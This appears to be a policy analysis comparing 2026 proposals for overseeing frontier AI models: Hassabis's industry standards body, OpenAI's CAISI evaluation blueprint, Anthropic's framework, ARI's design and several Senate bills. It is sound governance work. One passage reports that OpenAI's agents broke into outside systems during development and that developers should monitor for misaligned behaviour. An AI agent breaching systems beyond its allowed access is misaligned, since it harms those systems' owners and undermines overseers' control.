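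The body also needs time to become competent. The Council on Foreign Relations piece says that the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that this expertise is increasingly concentrated in private companies. CAISI, the existing government examiner, would have struggled to take on more work. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Kahn, amid a belief that the centre had lost influence in the administration's power struggles. Mandatory approval that took effect before the examiners were ready would produce the queue that Sacks feared. OpenAI's proposal also makes capacity a condition.

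Starting with a voluntary body also makes it easier to win consent. Kahn called the plan "politically astute", because an administration that had repeatedly rejected licensing might accept a voluntary body at arm's length from government, especially if the companies paid for it. Companies that have helped to write the tests will find it harder to attack them later, and they may be franker with examiners when a bad result can't block a release. A voluntary body can open without waiting for Congress. Hassabis told Axios he wanted his running within "months", ideally "before year-end", and a mandatory system that needed legislation would have had little chance of meeting that date.

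Hassabis's own forecast is a problem for this case. He thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, is "probably only a few short years away". A trial period helps only if it ends before the dangers it is meant to prepare for arrive, and his has no end date. The evidence from the trial may also be too favorable, because the developers most willing to submit their models are probably the more careful ones, and they may become less frank once a failed test can block a release.

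A law could deal with much of this without starting with mandatory approval. It could set a date by which a named agency must decide whether the protocol works, and require every Frontier Lab to take part in the trial while leaving each free to release its models.

### How FINRA works, and how far the comparison goes

FINRA is a private, non-profit body that oversees US brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it under a law from the 1930s.

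| | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | More than 3,000 firms; most brokers that deal with the public must join by law | The few developers with models above the thresholds, voluntarily at first |
| Funding | Mainly fees on members' revenue, staff and trades | Mostly from industry, with no formula |
| Board | More public governors than industry ones | An independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source members |
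| Rules | FINRA drafts them; the SEC publishes them for comment and must approve most of them | The body writes the tests and updates them, perhaps quarterly; no outside approval specified |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions, bans on individuals, expulsion of firms | In the second stage, no US deployment for a model that fails |
| Appeal | An internal panel, then the SEC, then a federal court | None specified |

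The comparison with FINRA works fairly well for funding and speed. Because FINRA charges fees, it can hire specialists without asking Congress for money, and its staff can draft technical rules for a government agency to check. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defended the idea, arguing that frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. A year earlier, the Examiner had published an argument that FINRA and similar bodies are opaque and unaccountable and should be abolished.

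FINRA's history offers a precedent for the two stages. Its main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered with the SEC in 1939 as a voluntary association. Firms had a strong incentive to join because members could give one another discounts that they denied to outsiders. Congress made membership of such an association compulsory in 1983. Hassabis hopes that status will provide some of that incentive for AI labs, and described being designated a Frontier Lab as a "prestige kind of asset".

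The comparison with FINRA no longer holds in the second stage. FINRA mainly polices conduct, such as whether brokers mislead customers, keep proper records and hold enough capital. It doesn't test whether a company's shares are safe to own before investors can buy them. Hassabis's body would decide whether a product may enter the market, and this would come close to creating a privately run version of the "FDA for AI" that the administration had rejected.

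FINRA can also demand records and testimony from its members and punish those that refuse. People who test AI models get access one release at a time, at each company's discretion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations piece. According to the same piece, an AI examiner would soon produce findings that were themselves national security assets, which no FINRA examination has ever done. With early access to every leading model, the body would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It would also depend heavily on each of its half a dozen or so members for funding, whereas FINRA can lose a member without much harm to its budget. The old complaint that FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it would therefore apply more strongly to the new body.

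A federal appeals court has limited what such a body can do alone. In 2024, it barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't constitutionally use that power without government review. The same reasoning could apply to a private body that keeps a model off the US market. A law creating the mandatory stage might therefore need to require a government agency to review each refusal within weeks, because a developer may have a newer model ready two months later.

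### The Treasury's version and the first reactions

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Trump had not yet looked at the plan. A body outside government fit what officials had already promised. In May, Hassett had said that nobody in the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026).

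The SEC was probably chosen for a legal reason, though it seems an odd supervisor for tests for hacking and biological weapons risks. Kahn notes that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. But that authority covers securities markets, and releasing an AI model isn't a securities transaction, so mandatory review would still require a new law. Claims Journal adds that it was unclear what tests the regulator would require, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

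Technology executives quickly praised Hassabis's essay. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, rival companies and European officials, so he had probably secured some of this support before he published. The support was also only for a general direction. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start, and Altman wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies.

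David Sacks was a more surprising supporter, because Hassabis was openly proposing the shift to mandatory review that Sacks had reportedly warned Trump about. Sacks still told people the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI, which suggests he cared about who regulated AI as well as whether the regulation was compulsory.

Some critics rejected the whole approach. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable" and would necessarily create conflicts of interest. In September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. The Council on Foreign Relations piece doubted that allies in Europe and Asia would accept an American body funded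 by industry as the judge of international standards. It didn't treat this as a reason to delay, and regarded a FINRA-style body as a reasonable starting point if its designers settled such questions first.

### From a federal body to an industry one

In August the administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation that would cover developers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Progress had reportedly stopped by the end of the month (Hess 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump about the proposed regulator (Constantin 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's later reporting, attributes the stall to opposition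 from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was already working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

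The authority's standards would cover pre-release testing, incident reports and the accreditation of independent auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Its enforcement powers were undecided, and the working group had not settled whether it should test models itself. CAISI already did some of this work, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources for the work ahead. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round of reviews, though their models could be included if they became capable enough.

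The authority could carry out the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's proposal, but it had no way to impose the mandatory second stage. As a private association, it could expel a member or refuse a certificate, which might matter to customers, but it couldn't keep a model off the US market. It would also lack the federal supervision that might help protect a coordinated slowdown from antitrust law.

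The White House backed a different arrangement on 29 September. Its accord with six companies came from Zuckerberg, who reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text, according to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Under the accord each company hires its own auditor, so there is no common examiner or test. In early December the companies were working to the accord's deadlines, but no law or executive order had created the body Hassabis described and there was no public sign that the three companies' authority had opened, so a working standards body looked unlikely by the end of the year.

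## Mandatory evaluation without a power to block: OpenAI's blueprint

Six weeks before Hassabis published his essay, OpenAI proposed a staged regime that relied on CAISI, an existing government examiner. OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, asked Congress to build up CAISI and then require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. The developer would still decide whether to release the model.

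Altman planned to use a visit to Washington that week to argue against government approval of new models and to ask for more money for the Commerce Department's testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Reuters noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed new releases, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had just filed for a share sale of its own, yet eight days after the blueprint it asked for the government to have the power to block releases.

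### Building up CAISI first

In the first stage, Congress would make CAISI permanent and fund it to evaluate models, write standards and certify private assessors. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. CAISI would get special powers to hire quickly and pay competitively, like those of the federal semiconductor programme, and could bring in AI researchers temporarily. National security and scientific agencies would lend it staff and share data on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It would also need classified computing facilities that could run frontier models.

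CAISI was far from this in 2026. Congress had allocated it $10 million in 2025, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The think tank IFP put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and thought that was too little for its existing work. Jay Obernolte, a House Republican, offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, FedScoop reported in July.

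CAISI also lacked influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI played only a peripheral role in that summer's decisions to freeze Anthropic's models and delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline. A director with direct access to a cabinet secretary might have had more say.

The second stage begins once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". Like Hassabis, OpenAI doesn't say who would decide when this condition had been met. But capacity is easier to check than whether tests catch dangerous models. For example, a law could make evaluation mandatory once CAISI had finished nine in ten of its voluntary reviews on time for six months. However, Congress could put off the requirement indefinitely by never funding the staff, and a well-staffed CAISI could still have poor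 tests.

### From evaluation to release

CAISI would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains in the system the public will use. It would therefore need something close to the finished product, whereas the June order's review window can open before those safeguards are ready. CAISI could recommend changes but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would then decide whether to deploy the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them.

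A law would set a deadline for each evaluation, though the blueprint doesn't suggest how long the evaluation period should be. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. The law would have to specify when the period begins. If it began when the developer gave notice, a developer could use up some of the time by supplying the model late or in a form that was hard to test. Starting the period when CAISI has working access would avoid this.

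Developers update their models often, so OpenAI wants thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. Whether an update crosses a threshold depends on the version it is compared with. Suppose a model needs a new evaluation when its score on some test rises by 10 points, and the developer releases three updates that each add 6. Comparing each update with the one before would never trigger a new evaluation, even though the score has risen by 18. Comparing each with the last version CAISI evaluated would trigger one at the second update. The blueprint also leaves open whether a change in safeguards would count. It should, because loosening safeguards could make a model much more dangerous even if its abilities stayed the same.

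Two other proposals would fill some of the gaps. First, CAISI-certified organisations would periodically assess developers above certain capability levels. These assessments would cover powerful models in internal use, which an evaluation tied to release can miss, and would track recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Second, federal agencies could not use frontier models that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released a model after CAISI missed its deadline might therefore lose government customers until the model was evaluated, so the developer would have a reason to help CAISI finish.

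### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

OpenAI argues that elected governments should set the rules for frontier AI, and that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". Developers could share a model with independent researchers before CAISI or at the same time. If CAISI missed a flaw, someone else might find it, and one examiner's mistaken finding would not keep a useful model from the public. The fixed deadline also protects gradual release, in which a developer releases a model in steps and learns from how people use it.

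Publication is supposed to put pressure on companies in place of a veto. A company that ignored a warning would have to explain itself to customers and legislators, and perhaps later to a court. Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought that having a civilian agency do mostly unclassified testing would keep the process from turning into licensing. He saw more risk of that in the classified process in Trump's order.

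But the findings that would alarm the public most are the hardest to publish. A report on how a model breaks into power stations would be useful to attackers, and parts of it might be classified. CAISI's freedom to publish was already in doubt. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to two White House officials in June, concerned reports that CAISI was under orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Requiring the developer to publish would bypass an order to CAISI, but the developer would then be summarising its own bad news. A law could address this by requiring CAISI to approve the summary, including what it leaves out.

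The blueprint doesn't specify what happens if CAISI concludes that a model is too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees. thezvi generally liked the proposal and found it hard to argue against a time-limited evaluation that doesn't block release. If the results were alarming enough, thezvi expected national security officials to step in, with or without specific authority, and the major companies to cooperate. The government's freeze of Anthropic's models that summer supports this, since it used export controls and needed no release gate. The freeze also weakens OpenAI's claim to have avoided a gatekeeper. Officials could still stop a model under other laws, and the blueprint's deadline and publication rules wouldn't apply when they did.

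### How far the duty would bind

The most detailed criticism came on 18 June from Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Her clause-by-clause markup of the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), argued that the evaluation is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. She wrote that without the power to withhold permission, CAISI would in practice be "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement".

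The ship-if-late rule makes this worse because it lets developers release models unevaluated when CAISI is too busy to finish on time. If developers submitted 36 models in a year and CAISI could finish only 24 evaluations on time, a third of the models could reach the public before their evaluations were finished. Models with unfamiliar abilities take longer to test, so CAISI would probably run out of time more often on the models that most needed its attention.

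OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses this by delaying the duty until CAISI has enough capacity, but Congress could later cut the budget, and companies could hire away the staff. Khan notes that the main expense is scarce specialists and classified facilities, because running a model for tests costs far less than training one. She doubts that faster hiring would close the pay gap with industry.

She suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. With a 30-day deadline and a single 15-day extension, for example, CAISI would have more time to finish, and no developer would wait more than 45 days. CAISI could then delay a release briefly but still not block it. This seems clearly better than the blueprint, with few drawbacks, provided that the law allows only one extension per model.

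An extension wouldn't help if CAISI finishes on time but the developer ignores its warning. Khan thinks disclosure beforehand and liability afterwards can work for most risks but not for the very worst. A court can't undo a biological attack, and a company may be unable to pay for the damage. Advice is also a weak safeguard for open-weight models, which developers can't recall if the warning proves right. Still, Khan counts the absence of a single government censor as a benefit of the design.

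Much of Khan's markup concerns work needed before the evaluation duty could be meaningful. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it examines, partly from measurements they supply, and Khan warns that a neutral law relying on tests written by industry is in effect an industry regime. She wants CAISI to keep the final say over the content of its methods, publish them and have others validate them.

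She also questions the plan to build a market of private assessors. Such markets make sense when government has too many assessments to do itself, but there are only about five frontier developers, so government examiners might be quicker to set up and more independent of the companies.

The most serious problem may be timing. In return for federal rules, OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks. California, New York and Illinois had by then passed or were considering laws on safety disclosure, with Illinois also covering independent audits. Congress could override these laws immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop its methods. Khan points out that developers could face no working state or federal rules in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal evaluations had begun.

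### What OpenAI asked for in September

OpenAI became less specific about CAISI as the year went on. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, OpenAI's global affairs chief still wanted the federal government to lead the testing, but said legislators should consider what role CAISI ought to play (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI had just been through the improvised review of GPT-5.6, and he asked for a "consistent and repeatable" process.

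By September OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, and the company was pressing Congress to act before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". He cited the June blueprint and listed common testing and independent assessment among its requirements, but didn't mention CAISI or repeat that the examiner should have no power to block. He also asked that developers be required to monitor models for misaligned behaviour and to promptly notify any organisation whose security a model had broken through during development or testing, which the blueprint had not spelled out. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws and work with other developers on voluntary standards.

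OpenAI's post does not request a release gate, though some coverage suggested it did. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the demands, while Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) listed no such gate. Lehane used the phrase only for a step that OpenAI had taken with its own model, GPT-6 Astra, before wider use inside the company. OpenAI runs this gate itself and can use it to stop a model. Its safety overview for Astra calls the gate "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use".

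Elsewhere in the post, Lehane came closer to proposing a government power to stop a model. He wrote that governments should "establish shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". A binding bar would go further than a release gate, because it could halt a model during training. He didn't say whether the bar would be binding or who would enforce it, and OpenAI later proposed, in November, that developers agree on limits to capability.

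The Next Web also complained that large developers already did everything on OpenAI's list, so a law would change little for them and burden smaller rivals. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, which would spare most startups. The complaint is stronger for a company about to join that group, the point at which Khan expected the evaluation to work like a tollbooth.

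The bills OpenAI supports give a better idea of what it would accept than the wording of the post. On 15 September it backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had supported such a federal mandate, although the blueprint had already asked for yearly audits. OpenAI was also the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical of the talks because they feared the result would let the industry police itself.

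## Binding approval from the start: Anthropic's framework and the bills in Congress

On 10 June 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic asked Congress to let the government stop a developer from deploying a model that poses an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI wanted to withhold that power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such risks had already arrived and that the law was falling behind them. Senators had been working on similar ideas since the previous autumn, but none of their bills had become law by early December.

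### Amodei's case for acting at once

In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic did not want a law of this kind. It thought AI might eventually help someone make a biological weapon, or act dangerously by itself, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could have given developers a lot of paperwork while missing the real risks. The company instead supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, hoping the evidence would help legislators write more precise laws later. Amodei still held a similar position publicly in October 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that he wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release.

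Eight months later Amodei wrote that "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Mythos Preview, which he thought proved that AI models had become tools of national and global strategic importance. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from models acting on their own might come soon after.

His preferred precedent is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can use them. Frontier models would have to go through technical testing and auditing, and government would block or reverse the release of any that fell short of high safety standards. The analogy fits the power to block or reverse releases better than it fits the tests. An aircraft that passes its tests will behave in much the same way for decades, but a developer may change a model within weeks, and its users will keep finding new things to do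 with it.

Amodei also makes an argument about timing that doesn't depend on the comparison with aircraft. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he thought that one or two more years of progress at the current rate would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If a voluntary trial ran from mid-2026 to mid-2027, and Congress only then began work on a binding law that took two years, developers would face their first requirement in mid-2029. This is a good reason not to delay legislation, but a weaker reason to reject a staged regime, because Congress could pass a single law now that contained both the voluntary and the binding stage.

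A defender of voluntary review could also count the Mythos episode as a success, since Anthropic kept the model from the public without any law requiring it to. Amodei's case for binding approval also assumes that some other developer with an equally capable model will be less careful. That seems very likely over a few years, though Mythos itself is not evidence for it.

Amodei takes seriously the usual objections to regulation, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs and that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily. In response, he would limit the power to four kinds of risk and include protections against political favouritism. He also thinks these limited powers may not be enough for long. If the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, he thinks government may need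 harsher measures, but he doesn't want Congress to adopt them yet.

### Whom Anthropic's framework would cover

The detailed version of Anthropic's proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), would cover a developer that meets two conditions. It must develop models that take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, and it must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

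The second condition exempts universities and most startups. It would also exempt a company with $300 million in AI revenue and $600 million in research spending, however dangerous its models. That matters most if the company publishes its models' parameters. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, since dangerous models may come to need less computing power.

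The four areas of risk are cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. This list is much broader than the June executive order, which covers only cyber capabilities, but it leaves out risks such as chemical weapons and political manipulation.

Developers would test their own models in each area and publish three kinds of document:

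- a safety framework, which explains how the company evaluates risks and makes decisions about deployment, and which it must then follow;
- a system card, whenever it releases a model that is materially more capable in one of the four areas than its earlier ones, or that has materially weaker safeguards;
- a risk report at least every six months, which covers all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones that it uses internally.

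Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, work with the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions. The developer could not stop it from publishing criticism unless the criticism revealed confidential information.

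Anthropic concedes that a mature industry of such evaluators doesn't exist yet. It also worries that developers would shop around for a lenient one. It suggests that government rate evaluators on their rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A common fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was judging. Anthropic says a government agency would ideally be able to do the whole job, and might eventually replace the private evaluators.

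### What it would take to block a model

Anthropic is less definite about enforcement than its chief executive is. It says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but it admits much room for debate about how to do this and offers legislators a set of options.

The main option is for a government agency to read the published documents and look for any of four violations, on which it could act. The first three are a missing report or evaluation that was required, an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, and an evaluator who had too little time or access to do the job properly. The fourth is a finding, by either the developer or the evaluator, that the models as deployed posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards working.

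The rule about time and access is a clever substitute for a fixed review window. OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer release a model if CAISI runs out of time, whereas under Anthropic's framework, releasing it before the evaluator has had enough time could itself be a violation. But the framework doesn't say how much time is enough, and developers and evaluators would probably often disagree about it.

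After finding a violation, the agency could seek a fine, or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek to restrict a model already in use. Whichever option Congress chose, developers would also face civil penalties for failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. The law would also prohibit false statements about compliance and protect employees who reported problems.

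These provisions probably do not amount to a release gate. The framework does not require a developer to wait for the agency's permission, and the evaluator's main task is to review the most recent risk report, which may be months old. If a developer publishes a report in January and releases new models in March and May, its next report is due in July, and the evaluator's verdict on the May model may not appear until August. The agency could then ban the developer's next release and perhaps restrict the May model. That remedy would be late but still useful if the model runs on the developer's own servers, and of very little use if the developer has published the model's parameters. Amodei wrote that releases should be "blocked or reversed", but the framework is much better at reversing them. A bill could fix this by requiring an independent evaluation before each release that needs a system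 card.

Anthropic also offers three protections against arbitrary use of the power, which Congress could combine as it liked:

- The agency might have to sue for any remedy. Where a catastrophe was imminent, it could impose a temporary one, which would lapse if no court upheld it within a set time.
- The agency could act only on the listed violations, and never on its own assessment of the risk.
- The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could challenge its decisions in an expedited court review.

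The second protection would make it hard for a president to punish a company he disliked by declaring its models dangerous. But if the developer and its evaluator both concluded that a model was safe, and an intelligence agency had good evidence that it wasn't, the regulator could not act on that evidence under this law. It would have to argue that the evaluation was defective.

Anthropic allows that legislators might "begin with a lighter-touch model" and return to the question as capabilities advance and evaluators improve, so its framework is partly a staged regime. Unlike Hassabis's plan, it would make testing and disclosure compulsory throughout and leave only the strength of the sanctions for later. Anthropic also takes the opposite position from OpenAI on state laws. It would let Congress override them only with a federal regime at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures,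 and only on the specific matters the federal law covered.

### Government as the only judge

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a stricter design in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would eventually let private examiners help government, but government "alone imposes every binding consequence".

ARI's threshold for computing power is 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's, but its financial threshold is lower, at $100 million or more spent on training AI models in the past year. The company with $300 million in revenue, which Anthropic's rules don't cover, would be covered by ARI's if it met both thresholds. A much richer company whose biggest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be covered by Anthropic's rules but not by ARI's. ARI expects the regulator to adjust the computing threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based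 on capabilities.

The design covers five areas of risk. It adds chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats to biological ones, and includes large-scale manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns. The regulator could add areas but not remove any. ARI also defines "deployment" to include a developer's internal use of a model, so its rules would apply well before public release.

The biggest difference is who decides what counts as safe. Under Anthropic's framework, each developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it, although an evaluator may criticise it. Under ARI's, the regulator sets minimum standards for every developer's framework and revises them on a fixed cycle, without ever lowering the level of safety. Federal examiners then check both whether the developer is following its framework and whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that fully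 complies with a weak framework would still fail.

Only the first check could ever pass to private verifiers, and ARI describes a gradual shift. Federal examiners would do all the work at first. Later, each developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each area of risk. In the last phase, two private verifiers would examine each area, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, and federal examiners would still do some of the examinations to maintain their skills. Developers' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. If good verifiers never appeared, the system would stay in the first phase.

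A developer's framework would have to state when the developer would stop developing or deploying a model. If someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI wants the developer to stop both until the dispute is settled. This could be the most powerful requirement in the document because, taken literally, it keeps a model off the market while there is uncertainty about a safeguard. A long dispute over one safeguard could delay a safe model, so a law would need a deadline for settling such disputes.

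Because standards take time to write, a senior official named in the law would also have an emergency power to order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model, or to withdraw one already in service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case quickly, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. Unlike Anthropic's more restrictive option, this power would let officials act on their own evidence first and defend it in court days later. The regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

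ARI's best argument for all this is that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" may be a little strong, since the best-known cases are the freeze of Anthropic's models and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. But those two cases are enough to support the main point, which is that officials can already hold back a model without giving the company a published standard to meet or a timetable for an answer. A law with criteria, deadlines and a judge could leave a developer better protected than it was in the summer of 2026.

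### Three measures in the Senate

In 2024, before any of these frameworks appeared, Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of senators proposed a Commerce Department office to review the safety of frontier AI models. The office would have issued what FedScoop called a "take-home test" for developers to evaluate their own systems for extreme risks.

Later proposals no longer left the test to the developer. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025 (summarised in Legisletter, 2025). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, followed in July 2026 with the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). In September 2026 news broke that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating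 a third measure with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) sets out its reported terms.

| | Hawley and Blumenthal | Warner, July 2026 | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Very good at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety | Those with the most advanced capabilities |
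| Examiner | Energy Department | National Security Agency (NSA) | In dispute |
| Timing | Programme starts within 90 days of enactment | Access at least 21 days before release | No published terms |
| What could stop a release | Failing to comply with the programme | Failing to give the NSA access | A government finding that the model is unsafe |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | No published terms |
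| Status | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 | Referred to the same committee, July 2026 | Talks stalled by 29 September 2026 |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill looks most like a release gate, since nobody could deploy a covered system without complying with the Energy Department's testing programme. But a developer might be able to comply by handing over a model for testing, even if the model then failed its tests. Choosing the Energy Department makes some sense because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has scientists with security clearances and secure computers. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

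Senator Mark Warner wanted to require government testing of the most advanced models, according to Curi's *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). His bill would require developers to give the government access to a model, but not to obtain its approval. At least 21 days before release, a developer would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center the model, including its trained parameters and the software needed to run it. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the bill does not make release depend on the NSA finishing its tests, specify what happens if they are unfinished after 21 days, or provide a process for settling disagreements over the results. A developer could therefore release the model after 21 days whatever the NSA had found.

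The bill would require developers to let the NSA examine their models, allow the agency to give advice, and impose a short delay before release. The June order's window has a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a law with a 21-day minimum could give examiners more time than they get now. Before a new model's release, companies that run power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could also use an NSA test bed to see how it would affect their systems, which would put something like Project Glasswing into law.

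The definition of a covered model includes any model that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, which might take in an open-weight model that was harmless until someone retrained it. A new board in NIST would develop the tests for deciding which abilities count. Five federal officials would each choose at least one member, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some from AI companies.

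The penalty clause in the U.S. Senate text is oddly drafted. A developer breaks the rule only by failing to give access on time, but its fine grows for each day that the model is on the market without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". A company that was late might therefore have to wait for advice it was free to ignore before the fine stopped growing. Few companies would reach that point, because the bill gives an offender seven days after a warning to withdraw the model and hand it over. The fines are also small. Thirty days of violation would cost at least $3 million under Warner's bill and at least $30 million under Hawley and Blumenthal's. A company that spends over $1 billion a year on research could easily afford the smaller minimum.

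By December, PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026) still listed Warner's July bill at the committee stage.

### The September draft

The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar mattered more than either bill, because Thune was the Senate majority leader and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the draft as early as the following week. The next day, Reuters described some of its contents in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), citing Senate aides and others close to the talks.

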